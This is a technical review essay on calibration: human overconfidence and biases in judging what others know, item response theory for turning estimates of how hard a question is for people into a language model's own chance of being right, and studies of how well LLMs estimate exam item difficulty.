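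Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, doubt that the effect reflects two ways of thinking. Someone who is too sure of an answer to a two-choice question overrates both their performance and the precision of their knowledge, and estimating the total number of correct answers largely avoids the second error. They add that randomly chosen questions include many easy ones, on which people tend to be underconfident.

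Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of subject matter by picking 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones. Students were just as overconfident on these. That result fits their theory, but difficulty could explain it equally well, because the chosen questions were both hard and unrepresentative. An experiment by Ronis and Yates gives the theory better support. People were more overconfident on general-knowledge questions than on predictions of basketball games, although the games were harder. The games could not have been picked for being misleading, because they had not been played yet.

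In a study that Gigerenzer and colleagues also cite, Allwood and Montgomery (1987) asked people how difficult each of 80 questions was for their peers. On average, people estimated that 57% of their peers would answer correctly, and 61% did. Their average confidence in their own answers was 74%. Their estimates about others were thus 4 points too low and their confidence 13 points too high. The estimates about others were better calibrated overall, but these averages don't show which judgement was better at picking out the wrong answers.

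### Why estimates about others move toward the average

Moore and Healy separate three errors that psychologists had all called overconfidence. Overestimation is believing you did better than you did, such as thinking you got five questions right when you got three. Overplacement is overrating how well you did compared with others. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate.

After a hard quiz, people tend to think they scored higher than they actually did, but also that others did better than they did. After an easy quiz, they tend to underestimate their score but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own results imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on what they expected beforehand, especially when judging others.

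Their model treats a score as the sum of two parts, the average score on the quiz and the person's own skill or luck. After the quiz, a person has only a rough impression y of the score. Let m be the score the person expected beforehand. Let v_S be the variance of quiz averages, v_L the variance of individual skill and luck, and v_E the variance of the error in the impression. If all three vary normally, Bayes' rule gives

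estimate of own score = m + (v_S + v_L)/(v_S + v_L + v_E) × (y − m)

estimate of another's score = m + v_S/(v_S + v_L + v_E) × (y − m)

The second fraction is smaller because skill and luck belong to one person, and only the difficulty of the quiz carries over to others.

Suppose a student expects 5 out of 10, and the variances are 4, 4 and 2. The student then moves 80% of the way from 5 to the impression when estimating their own score, and 40% of the way when estimating someone else's. If everyone scores 9 on an easy quiz and 1 on a hard one, and the student's impressions are accurate, the estimates are:

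| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| True score, for everyone | 9 | 1 |
| Estimate of own score | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Estimate of another's score | 6.6 | 3.4 |

On the easy quiz, the student underestimates their own score by 0.8 but still expects to have beaten the others by 1.6. On the hard quiz, the student overestimates their own score but expects to have done worse than the others. The student makes these errors despite reasoning correctly.

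To test the theory, Moore and Healy gave 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University 18 quizzes of ten trivia questions each. Before a quiz, participants expected an average score of 5.4 for themselves and the same for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They estimated both scores again after taking the quiz but before seeing the answers.

| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Overplacement |
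|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

If the earlier participants did equally well on average, people's guesses for them on the hard quizzes averaged about 2.9, which is more than two points too high. Their estimates for themselves were only 0.8 too high. In this experiment, people therefore judged others less accurately than themselves, the opposite of Allwood and Montgomery's result. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. People know when they can't name the best-selling album of all time, but when they choose between two options, they always have an answer and may not notice that it's wrong.

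The same pattern appears outside quizzes. Smokers overestimate their risk of lung cancer, yet believe their risk is lower than other smokers'. People also tend to overestimate how long short tasks will take, which is the reverse of the planning fallacy.

Moving every estimate toward the average makes the estimates poorly calibrated but doesn't change their order. In the worked example, both estimates put the easy quiz above the hard one. They must agree, because the student calculates both from the same impression. For the same reason, an estimate about others based only on one's own performance adds no information to a report about oneself.

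In a statistical model of how Moore and Healy's participants estimated their own quiz scores, a person's actual score had a weight of 0.86 and the average score on the quiz had a weight of 0.02. When they estimated someone else's score, the weights were 0.31 and 0.35. People therefore relied partly on their own results to judge others, but they also noticed signs of difficulty that those results did not reveal.

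### The curse of knowledge and false consensus

People who know the answer to a question give higher estimates of how many others know it than people who don't know the answer. Tullis and Feder (2022) describe this bias under its usual name, the curse of knowledge. Psychologists who have studied it include Nickerson, Baddeley and Freeman (1987), in *Are people's estimates of what other people know influenced by what they themselves know?*

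Such estimates can still be useful despite the bias. In *Accuracy and bias in estimates of others' knowledge*, Fussell and Krauss (1991) asked people what proportion of New Yorkers could identify each of 22 city landmarks from a picture. The estimates were good overall and distinguished famous buildings from obscure ones, though they were biased toward what the estimators themselves knew. People were relatively bad at estimating how much longer-term residents would differ from recent arrivals.

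People show a similar bias when they guess what others would choose, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that more than 60% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused guessed that about a third would agree.

The two groups can't both be right, but Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that each could be reasoning well. A person's own choice is a sample of one, and a sample of one is still evidence. Suppose you have no idea what share of students would wear the board, so that every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After seeing k of n people agree, your best estimate of the share is

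(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If you have observed only yourself, this gives an estimate of 2/3 if you agreed and 1/3 if you refused, which is close to what the students guessed. The consensus becomes false when people keep giving their own choice that much weight after learning what others chose. If you know that five of ten other students agreed, your own choice should shift the estimate only slightly, to 54% if you agreed or 46% if you refused.

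Knowing a fact is some evidence that it is widely known, and Moore and Healy's formula for other people's scores relies on this inference. The inference fails when your knowledge comes from a source that others lack. A teacher who has explained a theorem for twenty years can't judge how hard it is for new pupils by how easy she finds it.

The curse of knowledge can make people's estimates of what others know better predictors of their own success, because knowing an answer raises the estimate and also makes the person more likely to be right. But false beliefs raise the estimate too. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably expect most people to agree, and will rate the question as easy despite being wrong. Most research on this bias has measured whether estimates are too high on average, and much less has measured how well they separate easy questions from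 hard ones.

### Judging one's own memory and someone else's

People might still know something about their own chances that no estimate about others could supply. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) tested for this directly. Undergraduates tried to answer general-information questions. For answers they could not recall, they rated their feeling of knowing, meaning their sense that the answer was in memory somewhere. The study compared this rating with two other predictors of the person's memory performance: other people's feeling of knowing for the same question, and the question's measured difficulty. A person's own rating can predict better than both only if it draws on something particular to that person.

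Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, compared people's predictions about their own memory with other people's predictions about it. They had 106 people attempt general-information questions, predict which of the missed answers they would later recognise, and take a multiple-choice test on them. Other people predicted the same test results. This design separates what only the person can sense from behaviour that anyone could observe, such as a long pause before giving up. The study tested only answers that people had failed to recall, so it leaves out the confident mistakes that do the most damage in other settings.

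Allwood and Johansson (2004), in *Actor–Observer differences in realism in confidence and frequency judgments*, had participants judge their own and another person's answers to two-choice questions. In both experiments, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were their own. They were more overconfident about their own answers than about the other person's in the first experiment, but not in the second.

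Earlier studies disagreed about whether people judge their own answers better than observers do. Koehler (1994) found that people who had produced answers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who only evaluated them, but Harvey, Koehler and Ayton (1997) found no difference when some participants judged treatment decisions that others had made. The studies used different tasks and confidence scales, so their results are hard to reconcile. Any such advantage seems to depend on the task. The observers also judged a specific person's answer rather than estimating how many people would get a question right.

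### When the majority is wrong

People's predictions of how others will answer can reveal an error that neither votes nor confidence would show. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

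One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because Philadelphia is large and historic, but the capital is Harrisburg. In an interview that RetailWire quotes, McCoy said only a third of MIT students got it right. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, since people on both sides were about equally sure. But those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than people had predicted, so the rule picks "no".

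Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with a model of ideal reasoners. Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 7/12 chance that Philadelphia is the capital. They also know that 20/21 of people would say yes if it were, and 2/3 would if it were not. Someone whose own memory points to yes updates to

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

and so expects a yes vote of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 86%. Someone whose memory points to no is 5/6 sure of that answer and expects a yes vote of 71%. Everyone's prediction falls between the vote in the real world and the vote in the imagined one, so the true answer always does better than predicted.

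A similar question asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. With other starting beliefs, the model produces exactly the same votes and the same confidence for this question, and only the predictions differ:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes vote | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
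| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where they also asked people how confident they were, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It made 22% fewer errors than a method that picked the answer with the higher average confidence, though chance could explain that last difference.

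The gains depended on how much people knew about how others would answer. The rule cut the majority's errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia. The average prediction was close to an even split, between 40% and 60%, for 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the other questions. When people have no idea how others will answer and predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

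The rule corrects a crowd's answer, and a single person can't apply it to their own. In the Philadelphia example, expected agreement could even mislead an individual. In the model, people who are right expect only 29% of people to agree with them, while those who are wrong expect 86%, so anyone who trusted the answers with the most expected agreement would trust the wrong ones. Confidence is a better guide in the model, where people who are right are 83% confident and those who are wrong are 67% confident, but the real respondents' confidence barely differed between the two groups.

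Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the rule to language models and proved that, under their assumptions, the correct answer's average lead is no larger under the rule than under majority voting. They suggest that language models share fewer systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves less for the rule to correct. However, they calculated the predictions from how often the models' answers matched across many questions, instead of asking the models to predict each other's answers. Unlike the predictions about Philadelphia, such averages can't show that a particular question is deceptive.

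## Turning difficulty for others into a model's own chance of being right

Suppose a model estimates that 30% of people would answer a question correctly. Predicting whether the model itself will be right also requires knowing how much better or worse than people it is at such questions. Test designers have a standard formula for combining the estimate with this difference in ability.

### The Rasch model

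Item response theory is a family of statistical models that explain test results by the abilities of the test-takers and the properties of the questions. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the simplest of them in 1960. It gives each test-taker one ability and each question one difficulty, on the same scale:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the ability is 1 unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is 2 units higher.

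The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the inverse of σ. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.85 and 70% becomes 0.85. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are ability minus difficulty. If a language model's ability is 2 units above people's, its log-odds are 2 higher than theirs on every question. This constant difference is the model's offset.

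For the question that 30% of people get right, the calculation is

−0.85 + 2 = 1.15, and σ(1.15) = 0.76

The model therefore has a 76% chance of being right. Anyone who read "30%" as its confidence would expect it to fail on a question it usually gets right. Over many such questions, stating 30% would give a Brier score of 0.39, compared with 0.18 for stating 76%.

| Share of people who are right | Model 2 units above people | Model 1 unit below people |
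|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 4% |
| 30% | 76% | 14% |
| 50% | 88% | 27% |
| 70% | 95% | 46% |
| 90% | 99% | 77% |

An offset of 2 raises an estimate of 30% by 46 percentage points but an estimate of 90% by only 9, so adding a fixed number of points would not work. The offset also leaves the questions in the same order, so an estimate about others can rank a model's answers well even when it is badly wrong as a probability.

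Guessing complicates the conversion. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out the usual extensions of the Rasch model, which add a slope for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and a floor c for lucky guesses:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

With four options, c might be 0.25. If 30% of people then answer correctly, most people are guessing, and the σ part of the formula is only about 7%. With a slope of 1, an offset of 2 raises the model's chance to 51%. If c were set to 0, the same offset would raise it to 76%.

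People also differ in ability, and the share who are right is an average over all of them. That share is closer to 50% than the chance that a person of average ability is right. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 units and 30% of people are right, a person of average ability has about a 24% chance of being right. A model 2 units above that person has about a 70% chance.

### Questions that suit one model and not another

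The Rasch model assumes that the same questions are hard for everyone. A single ability can't describe a language model that beats most people at chemistry but loses to them at local football. A third term allows for this:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty + deviation)

The deviation is specific to one model and one question. It is positive if the question is easier for the model than the model's ability and the question's difficulty would suggest, and negative if the question is harder.

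*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from Japanese quizzes. The question asks for the portable light, often used for camping, whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". People answered "lantern" 67% of the time, but GPT-4o often answered "torch". A model with an offset of 2 should have a 94% chance of answering this question correctly. If it is wrong more often than right, its deviation must be below −2.7, which more than cancels its advantage of 2 over people.

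Models with similar overall scores can still differ widely in which questions they get right. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 questions.

Some deviations had little to do with the subject of the question. On a set of yes/no puzzles, one model was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "no". Another did the reverse. No estimate of how hard the puzzles are for people could predict such errors.

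Luo and colleagues also tested whether deviations help predict withheld results. Their baseline already accounted for differences in how well each of 100 language models did on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding a term for the match between language model and question lowered the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.105 and the log loss, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, from 0.354 to 0.332.

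Difficulty for people can also be a poor guide to a model's success across a whole subject. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on trivia at three levels, from beginner to expert. On the six topics that were hardest for the models, people did gradually worse as the level rose, while the models stayed near chance. An estimate of people's success would rank those questions correctly for people but would be almost useless for predicting which ones the models get right.

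### Fitting the offset

Each model needs its own offset. For *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors compiled 200 Dutch word puzzles and had three people attempt each one. They then grouped the puzzles by how many of the three succeeded:

| People who solved it | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 27B | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 72.5% | 21.3% | 51.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 of 3 | 90.4% | 33.3% | 57.1 | 2.9 |
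| 2 of 3 | 93.4% | 41.5% | 51.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 of 3 | 95.3% | 55.8% | 39.5 | 2.8 |

On puzzles that one person in three solved, Gemma 3 27B did about as well as people, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better by nearly 3 units of log-odds. An estimate that a third of people would solve a puzzle therefore means a 33% chance of success for Gemma 3 27B and a 90% chance for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Rasch model predicts that the log-odds gap between the two models is constant across puzzles, and it is close to constant except on the hardest ones.

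The data fit less well in another respect. Between puzzles that one person solved and puzzles that two solved, the people's log-odds rise by 1.39, but Sol's rise by only 0.41 and Gemma's by 0.35. One reason is that three attempts measure difficulty poorly. A puzzle that one person in three solved might be one that 60% of Dutch speakers would solve. The conversion therefore needs a slope as well as an offset:

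P(correct) = σ(a + b × log-odds of the estimate)

When b is 1, this is the Rasch model and a is the offset. A smaller b makes the prediction depend less on the estimate, as a smaller r does in Kahneman and Tversky's correction.

To find a and b, one collects the model's estimates about others on questions with known answers and records whether the model itself was right. Logistic regression then picks the values that make those results most probable. Suppose the model estimates 30% on 50 questions and gets 38 right, then estimates 70% on another 50 and gets 47 right. An offset of 2 with a slope of 1 predicts 38.0 and 47.3, very close to the actual counts. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same principle to measure a new model's ability from questions whose difficulty is already known.

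With a hundred questions and the slope held at 1, the 95% interval for the offset in this example runs from about 1.4 to 2.6, which puts the model's chance on a 30% question between 64% and 85%. Four times as many questions would halve the width of the interval for the offset.

The largest application of this kind of curve uses people's working time instead of their success rate. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, timed software engineers on programming tasks and then ran AI agents on the same tasks. Its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fits each agent's chance of success with

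P(success) = σ(slope × (log of the agent's time horizon − log of the human time))

An AI agent's time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the agent completes half the time, so it serves as a measure of the agent's ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They tested fitted curves relating success to human time on groups of related tasks left out of the fitting. Curves with the same slope for all systems and a separate offset for each did better than curves with separate slopes on 11 of 12 scores.

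A flexible curve did even better than the straight line, because tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Human time therefore barely predicts which tasks in that range a system will fail, and a fitted offset cannot supply the missing information.

### When nobody says who "people" are

Asking a model what share of "people" would know an answer leaves the choice of population to the model. This is sometimes harmless. Suppose quiz players are 1.5 units better than the general public. If a model always estimates for quiz players, its estimates are all 1.5 units higher, but the fitted offset falls from 2 to 0.5, so the predictions stay the same.

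Changing the population from one question to the next causes errors. A model might estimate difficulty for quiz players on a question about opera and for the general public on one about cooking. No single offset corrects both estimates, so the switching acts as noise. A fixed offset also doesn't help if the populations find different questions hard. For example, naming Australia's capital is easier for Australians than for Europeans.

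Measured difficulty can have the same fault. METR had no usable timings of engineers for 29% of its tasks, so it used an expert's figure instead. One of Nguyen and Fithian's conditions for trusting the result is that such a measure means the same thing on every task.

### When an estimate about others ranks better

A self-report can account for how the model differs from others, but it could also be noisier than an estimate of difficulty for others. A calculation with invented numbers compares the two effects.

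Let the model's true log-odds of answering a question correctly be the sum of two independent parts. Shared difficulty has variance B across questions, and the model's own deviations have variance D. The self-report measures the sum with independent noise of variance N_self. The estimate about others measures only the shared part, with independent noise of variance N_others.

The squared correlation between two quantities is their covariance squared, divided by the product of their variances. The self-report has covariance B + D with the true log-odds, and the estimate about others has covariance B. This gives

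self-report: (B + D) / (B + D + N_self)

estimate about others: B² / ((B + N_others) × (B + D))

If all the parts vary normally, the signal with the higher squared correlation also has the higher AUROC. With B = 1, N_self = 1 and N_others = 0.3, the results are:

| Variance of own deviations (D) | Self-report | Estimate about others | Best weighting of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
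| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

At these noise levels, the estimate about others scores higher than the self-report only when the model's own deviations are small (D below 0.34). Better knowledge of other people can improve the estimate, but even a perfect one can't score above B / (B + D). At D = 0.8 that limit is 0.56, below the self-report's 0.64.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the result. If the model switches at random between quiz players and the general public, which are 1.5 units apart, the noise in its estimate about others rises from 0.3 to 0.86. At D = 0.2, this lowers the estimate's score from 0.64 to 0.45, which is below the self-report's score.

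The curse of knowledge can also have the opposite effect. Suppose it adds half of each deviation to the estimate about others. At D = 0.8, the estimate's score then rises from 0.43 to 0.73, and it beats the self-report because it is biased about other people.

The formula also favors self-reports by assuming that they fully reflect the model's deviations. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found little sign of this in 20 models. If a self-report contains only shared difficulty and noise, the signal with less noise is the better predictor, whatever the size of D.

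### A fair test

Two signals on different scales need conversion before anyone can compare their errors. The curve that turns an estimate about others into a probability also works on stated confidence, where statisticians call it Platt scaling:

P(correct) = σ(a + b × log-odds of the stated confidence)

Fitting such a curve can greatly improve one measure and leave another unchanged. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to the confidence that language models stated in 1,953 of their answers. ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.326 to 0.232, but AUROC stayed at 0.610. Researchers who fitted a curve to only one of two signals could mistake the resulting improvement for evidence that this signal was better. The improved Brier score was still only slightly better than the 0.249 that would come from stating 53% for every answer, roughly the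 share that were right.

AUROC stays the same because an increasing curve never reverses the order of two answers. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves more generally that if a threshold on the fitted probabilities selects a set of answers, some threshold on the raw confidence selects the same set.

In Shen's experiments, the small model Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly. Platt scaling with 200 labelled questions cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.030. The scaled scores were almost perfectly calibrated, but with an AUROC of 0.516, they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

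The self-report and the estimate about others need the same adjustable parameters in the fit. Temperature scaling, a popular method, has a slope but no offset, so it can't move a stated 90% below 50%, however often the model is wrong. On the same science questions, it left Gemma's ECE at 0.262. Comparing a self-report corrected this way with an estimate about others that had its own offset would put the self-report at a disadvantage.

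Another problem with more flexible curves is that they can give several answers the same probability. Isotonic regression does this because it fits a series of rising steps and assigns one probability to each step. These ties can hide real differences between answers, but they can also remove misleading ones. In Hayes and colleagues' data, isotonic regression raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.610 to 0.644. It lowered the AUROC of their own system, a small model trained to judge other models' answers, from 0.874 to 0.866 on average.

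A fair comparison could therefore run as follows:

1. Ask the same model for both signals on the same questions and at the same stage, either before or after it answers, and name the population.
2. Set some questions aside for testing. Keep rewordings of a question, and repeated answers to it, on the same side of the split.
3. On the remaining questions, fit a curve with an offset and a slope to each signal separately. Replies of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so move them slightly inward first, by the same rule for both signals.
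4. On the test questions, compare the Brier scores and AUROCs of the two signals.
5. Fit a third curve that uses both signals, and check whether it beats each of them on the test questions:

P(correct) = σ(a + b₁ × log-odds of the self-report + b₂ × log-odds of the estimate about others)

Each curve should be fitted to one model and one kind of task. Shen found that a separate temperature for each model and task gave an average ECE of 0.072, against 0.155 for one temperature per task and 0.157 for a single temperature overall. But separate curves can change how answers from different tasks rank against each other when a researcher pools them. A rise in the pooled AUROC may then reflect only that some tasks are easier than others, so computing AUROC within each task is safer.

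The combined curve should be compared with a strong baseline. When Hayes and colleagues combined stated confidence with response length, AUROC was 0.649, compared with 0.610 for confidence alone and 0.566 for length alone. But confidence alone reached 0.644 with the more flexible isotonic curve, so most of the gain over 0.610 may not come from adding length.

Even a real gain from adding the self-report would not prove that the model has private self-knowledge. In the invented example with D = 0, the model does not deviate from the shared difficulty, but using both signals raises the score from 0.77 to 0.81 because two noisy readings of that difficulty give a more accurate estimate than one. Replacing the model's guess with the measured results of many similar models would remove most of that noise. If the self-report still improved predictions on new questions, it would probably contain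 information specific to the model.

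## How well models estimate difficulty for people

Exam boards usually try out new questions on real students, so they know how many people get each one right. Researchers can ask a language model to rate the same questions and compare its ratings with the students' results. Most of these studies come from education, where a model that could judge difficulty would save the cost of the trials. The studies also show whether a model's estimates of difficulty for people are accurate enough to be worth converting into estimates of its own chance of success.

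Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models the questions from four exams. The student data were reliable. For example, over 300 medical students answered each question on the medical exam. The models saw each question with its correct answer and rated its difficulty, using a numerical scale for two exams and easy, medium or hard for the other two. The study compared these ratings with the students' results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

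| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 (GPT-5) |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 (GPT-4.1) |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-32B) |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation over the four exams, at 0.44. If ratings and difficulties were jointly normal, ratings with that correlation would put about 65% of question pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

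Stronger models estimated difficulty better, but only up to a point. The average correlation was 0.04 for Llama 2 7B, 0.24 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.40 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 got the best exam scores overall, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.34, and 0.25 on SAT maths.

The models' ratings agreed with each other more than with the students' results, which limits how much averaging can help. On SAT maths, averaging the ratings of the 14 best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker models then lowered it. On the medical exam, averaging lowered the correlation from the start.

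People also find this task hard. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that expert judges' ratings agree only moderately with measured difficulty.

### The right order and the right level

A model can rank questions correctly by difficulty and still rate all of them as too easy. Adding a fitted offset to its ratings corrects that bias but doesn't fix errors in the ranking.

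*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested whether models put questions in the right order of difficulty and whether they rate them at the right level. Ten models rated each of 1,031 questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. The study compared these ratings with official difficulties from item response theory, converted to the same scale. All ten models rated the questions too easy on average: o3 by about 3 points, GPT-4o by 1.8 and most of the others by about 1.

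Adding a constant to o3's ratings cut their root-mean-square error from 3.5 points to 1.8. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large misses. The rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 with each model's best prompt.

Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced an error of only 1.19. All ten models did worse than that, even after the constant had corrected their level, because their ratings varied too much for how little they knew. Kahneman and Tversky's correction would shrink the ratings toward the average. If the best correlation, 0.37, held for the ratings themselves as well as for their order, the error after shrinking would be about

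1.19 × √(1 − 0.37²) = 1.11

which is 7% better than knowing nothing about the individual questions.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. In maths, students found questions with diagrams or tables easier than questions without them, while the models rated both kinds about the same. The models worked from written descriptions of the images, which may have hidden what made those questions easier.

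The level error may come partly from the scale, since most of the prompts included no rated examples to show what a 6 meant. A model might make a smaller error if asked what share of people answer correctly, because that share has a definite meaning.

The bias toward "easy" also appears when models label questions easy, medium or hard. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, split roughly equally among the three levels, and tested the models on 217 of them. GPT-5 labelled no questions hard. It labelled 57% of the hard questions easy and the rest medium. GPT-5.4 correctly labelled fewer than 5% of the hard questions, while the older GPT-4.1, at its best setting, correctly labelled 43%.

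GPT-5 ordered the questions by difficulty about as well as GPT-4o (rank correlation 0.46 against 0.45), but gave the right difficulty label less often (39% against 46%). GPT-5 did better on both measures with minimal reasoning, labelling 50% of the questions correctly with a correlation of 0.52. Wang and colleagues suggest that the curse of knowledge may explain why advanced models underrate difficulty.

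After training on about 1,000 questions with known labels, ConvBERT, a much smaller language model, reached a rank correlation of 0.63, slightly above the 0.60 that GPT-4.1 reached without that training. The text of a reading question may not contain enough information to predict its difficulty much better.

Naming the population did not reliably improve the ratings either. Brant and colleagues had four models rate the Brazilian questions for students in seven countries, including Finland, the Philippines and Brazil. The average ratings differed between countries by only about 0.35 points, and the differences did not consistently follow how well students in those countries perform.

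### Simulated students

Researchers can ask a model to play a student instead of asking it how hard a question is for students. Li and colleagues had models rate the questions while playing a weak, an average and a strong student. Playing a single role improved some models' ratings and worsened others'. Averaging each model's ratings over all the prompts raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise and doubt that the models were simulating students.

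For GPT-5, however, a single role was enough to improve its estimates. Wang and colleagues report that when GPT-5 rated questions as a weak student, its correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.50 and its share of correct labels rose from 38% to 49%. It also began to label some questions hard. With only three labels, a model that rates nearly every question easy produces many ties, so underestimating difficulty also makes its ranking less accurate. GPT-4.1 had less of this problem, and the same role did not improve its rank correlation. The 1,338 questions in this test appear to be the SAT reading and writing questions that Li and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent.

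In Li and colleagues' tests, playing a weak student typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 answered 95.8% of the Cambridge questions correctly as itself and 95.7% as a weak student.

To simulate a whole class, Zhou and colleagues took 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered and asked each model 536 times for the answers "a typical student" would write. Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning switched on, produced only three different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 among the real students.

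Part of the error comes from the prompt. If 60% of students solve a problem, the typical student solves it, so a model that correctly predicts the typical student's result 536 times gives a pass rate of 100%.

Zhou and colleagues then told the model which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each simulated student had mastered. In one version they assigned the skills at random, and in another they used the same combinations as in the real class. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty, and the gap between the average simulated and real pass rates in percentage points.

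| Simulated students | Gemini 3.0 Flash, order | Gemini 3.0 Flash, level | Qwen 3.5 122B, order | Qwen 3.5 122B, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical student | 0.24 | +44 | 0.50 | +3 |
| Random skills | 0.86 | −16 | 0.47 | −15 |
| Skills as in the real class | 0.90 | +5 | 0.51 | −7 |

The skill profiles greatly improved Gemini's simulation but barely improved the order of Qwen's difficulty estimates. The last row also makes the results look better than they are, because Zhou and colleagues estimated the mix of skills from the same 536 students whose results they were trying to reproduce. Researchers have analysed this test for decades, so its problems and results may have been in the models' training data.

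Simulating varied students has also worked with less detailed profiles. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Acquaye and colleagues in which models played students at the four achievement levels of the American national maths assessment, in realistic proportions. The resulting order of difficulty correlated with the real one at 0.75 to 0.82. Both successes were in school maths, where the skills and levels are well known. It is less clear how to write such profiles for a factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is.

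### Difficulty in a model's activations

A model might contain information about difficulty that isn't reflected in its ratings. As it processes a question, it computes numbers called activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested whether a linear probe could predict difficulty from these activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to examples of known difficulty. They took 500 questions from each of three sets. For up to 60 models, they repeatedly fitted probes on 400 of a set's questions and tested them on the other 100.

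| Questions | Whose results defined difficulty | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC maths contests | People | 0.88 |
| Codeforces programming contests | People | 0.81 |
| GSM8K school maths | Language models | 0.58 |

Large models were not necessary for this. A Llama model with only one billion parameters reached 0.83 on the maths contests.

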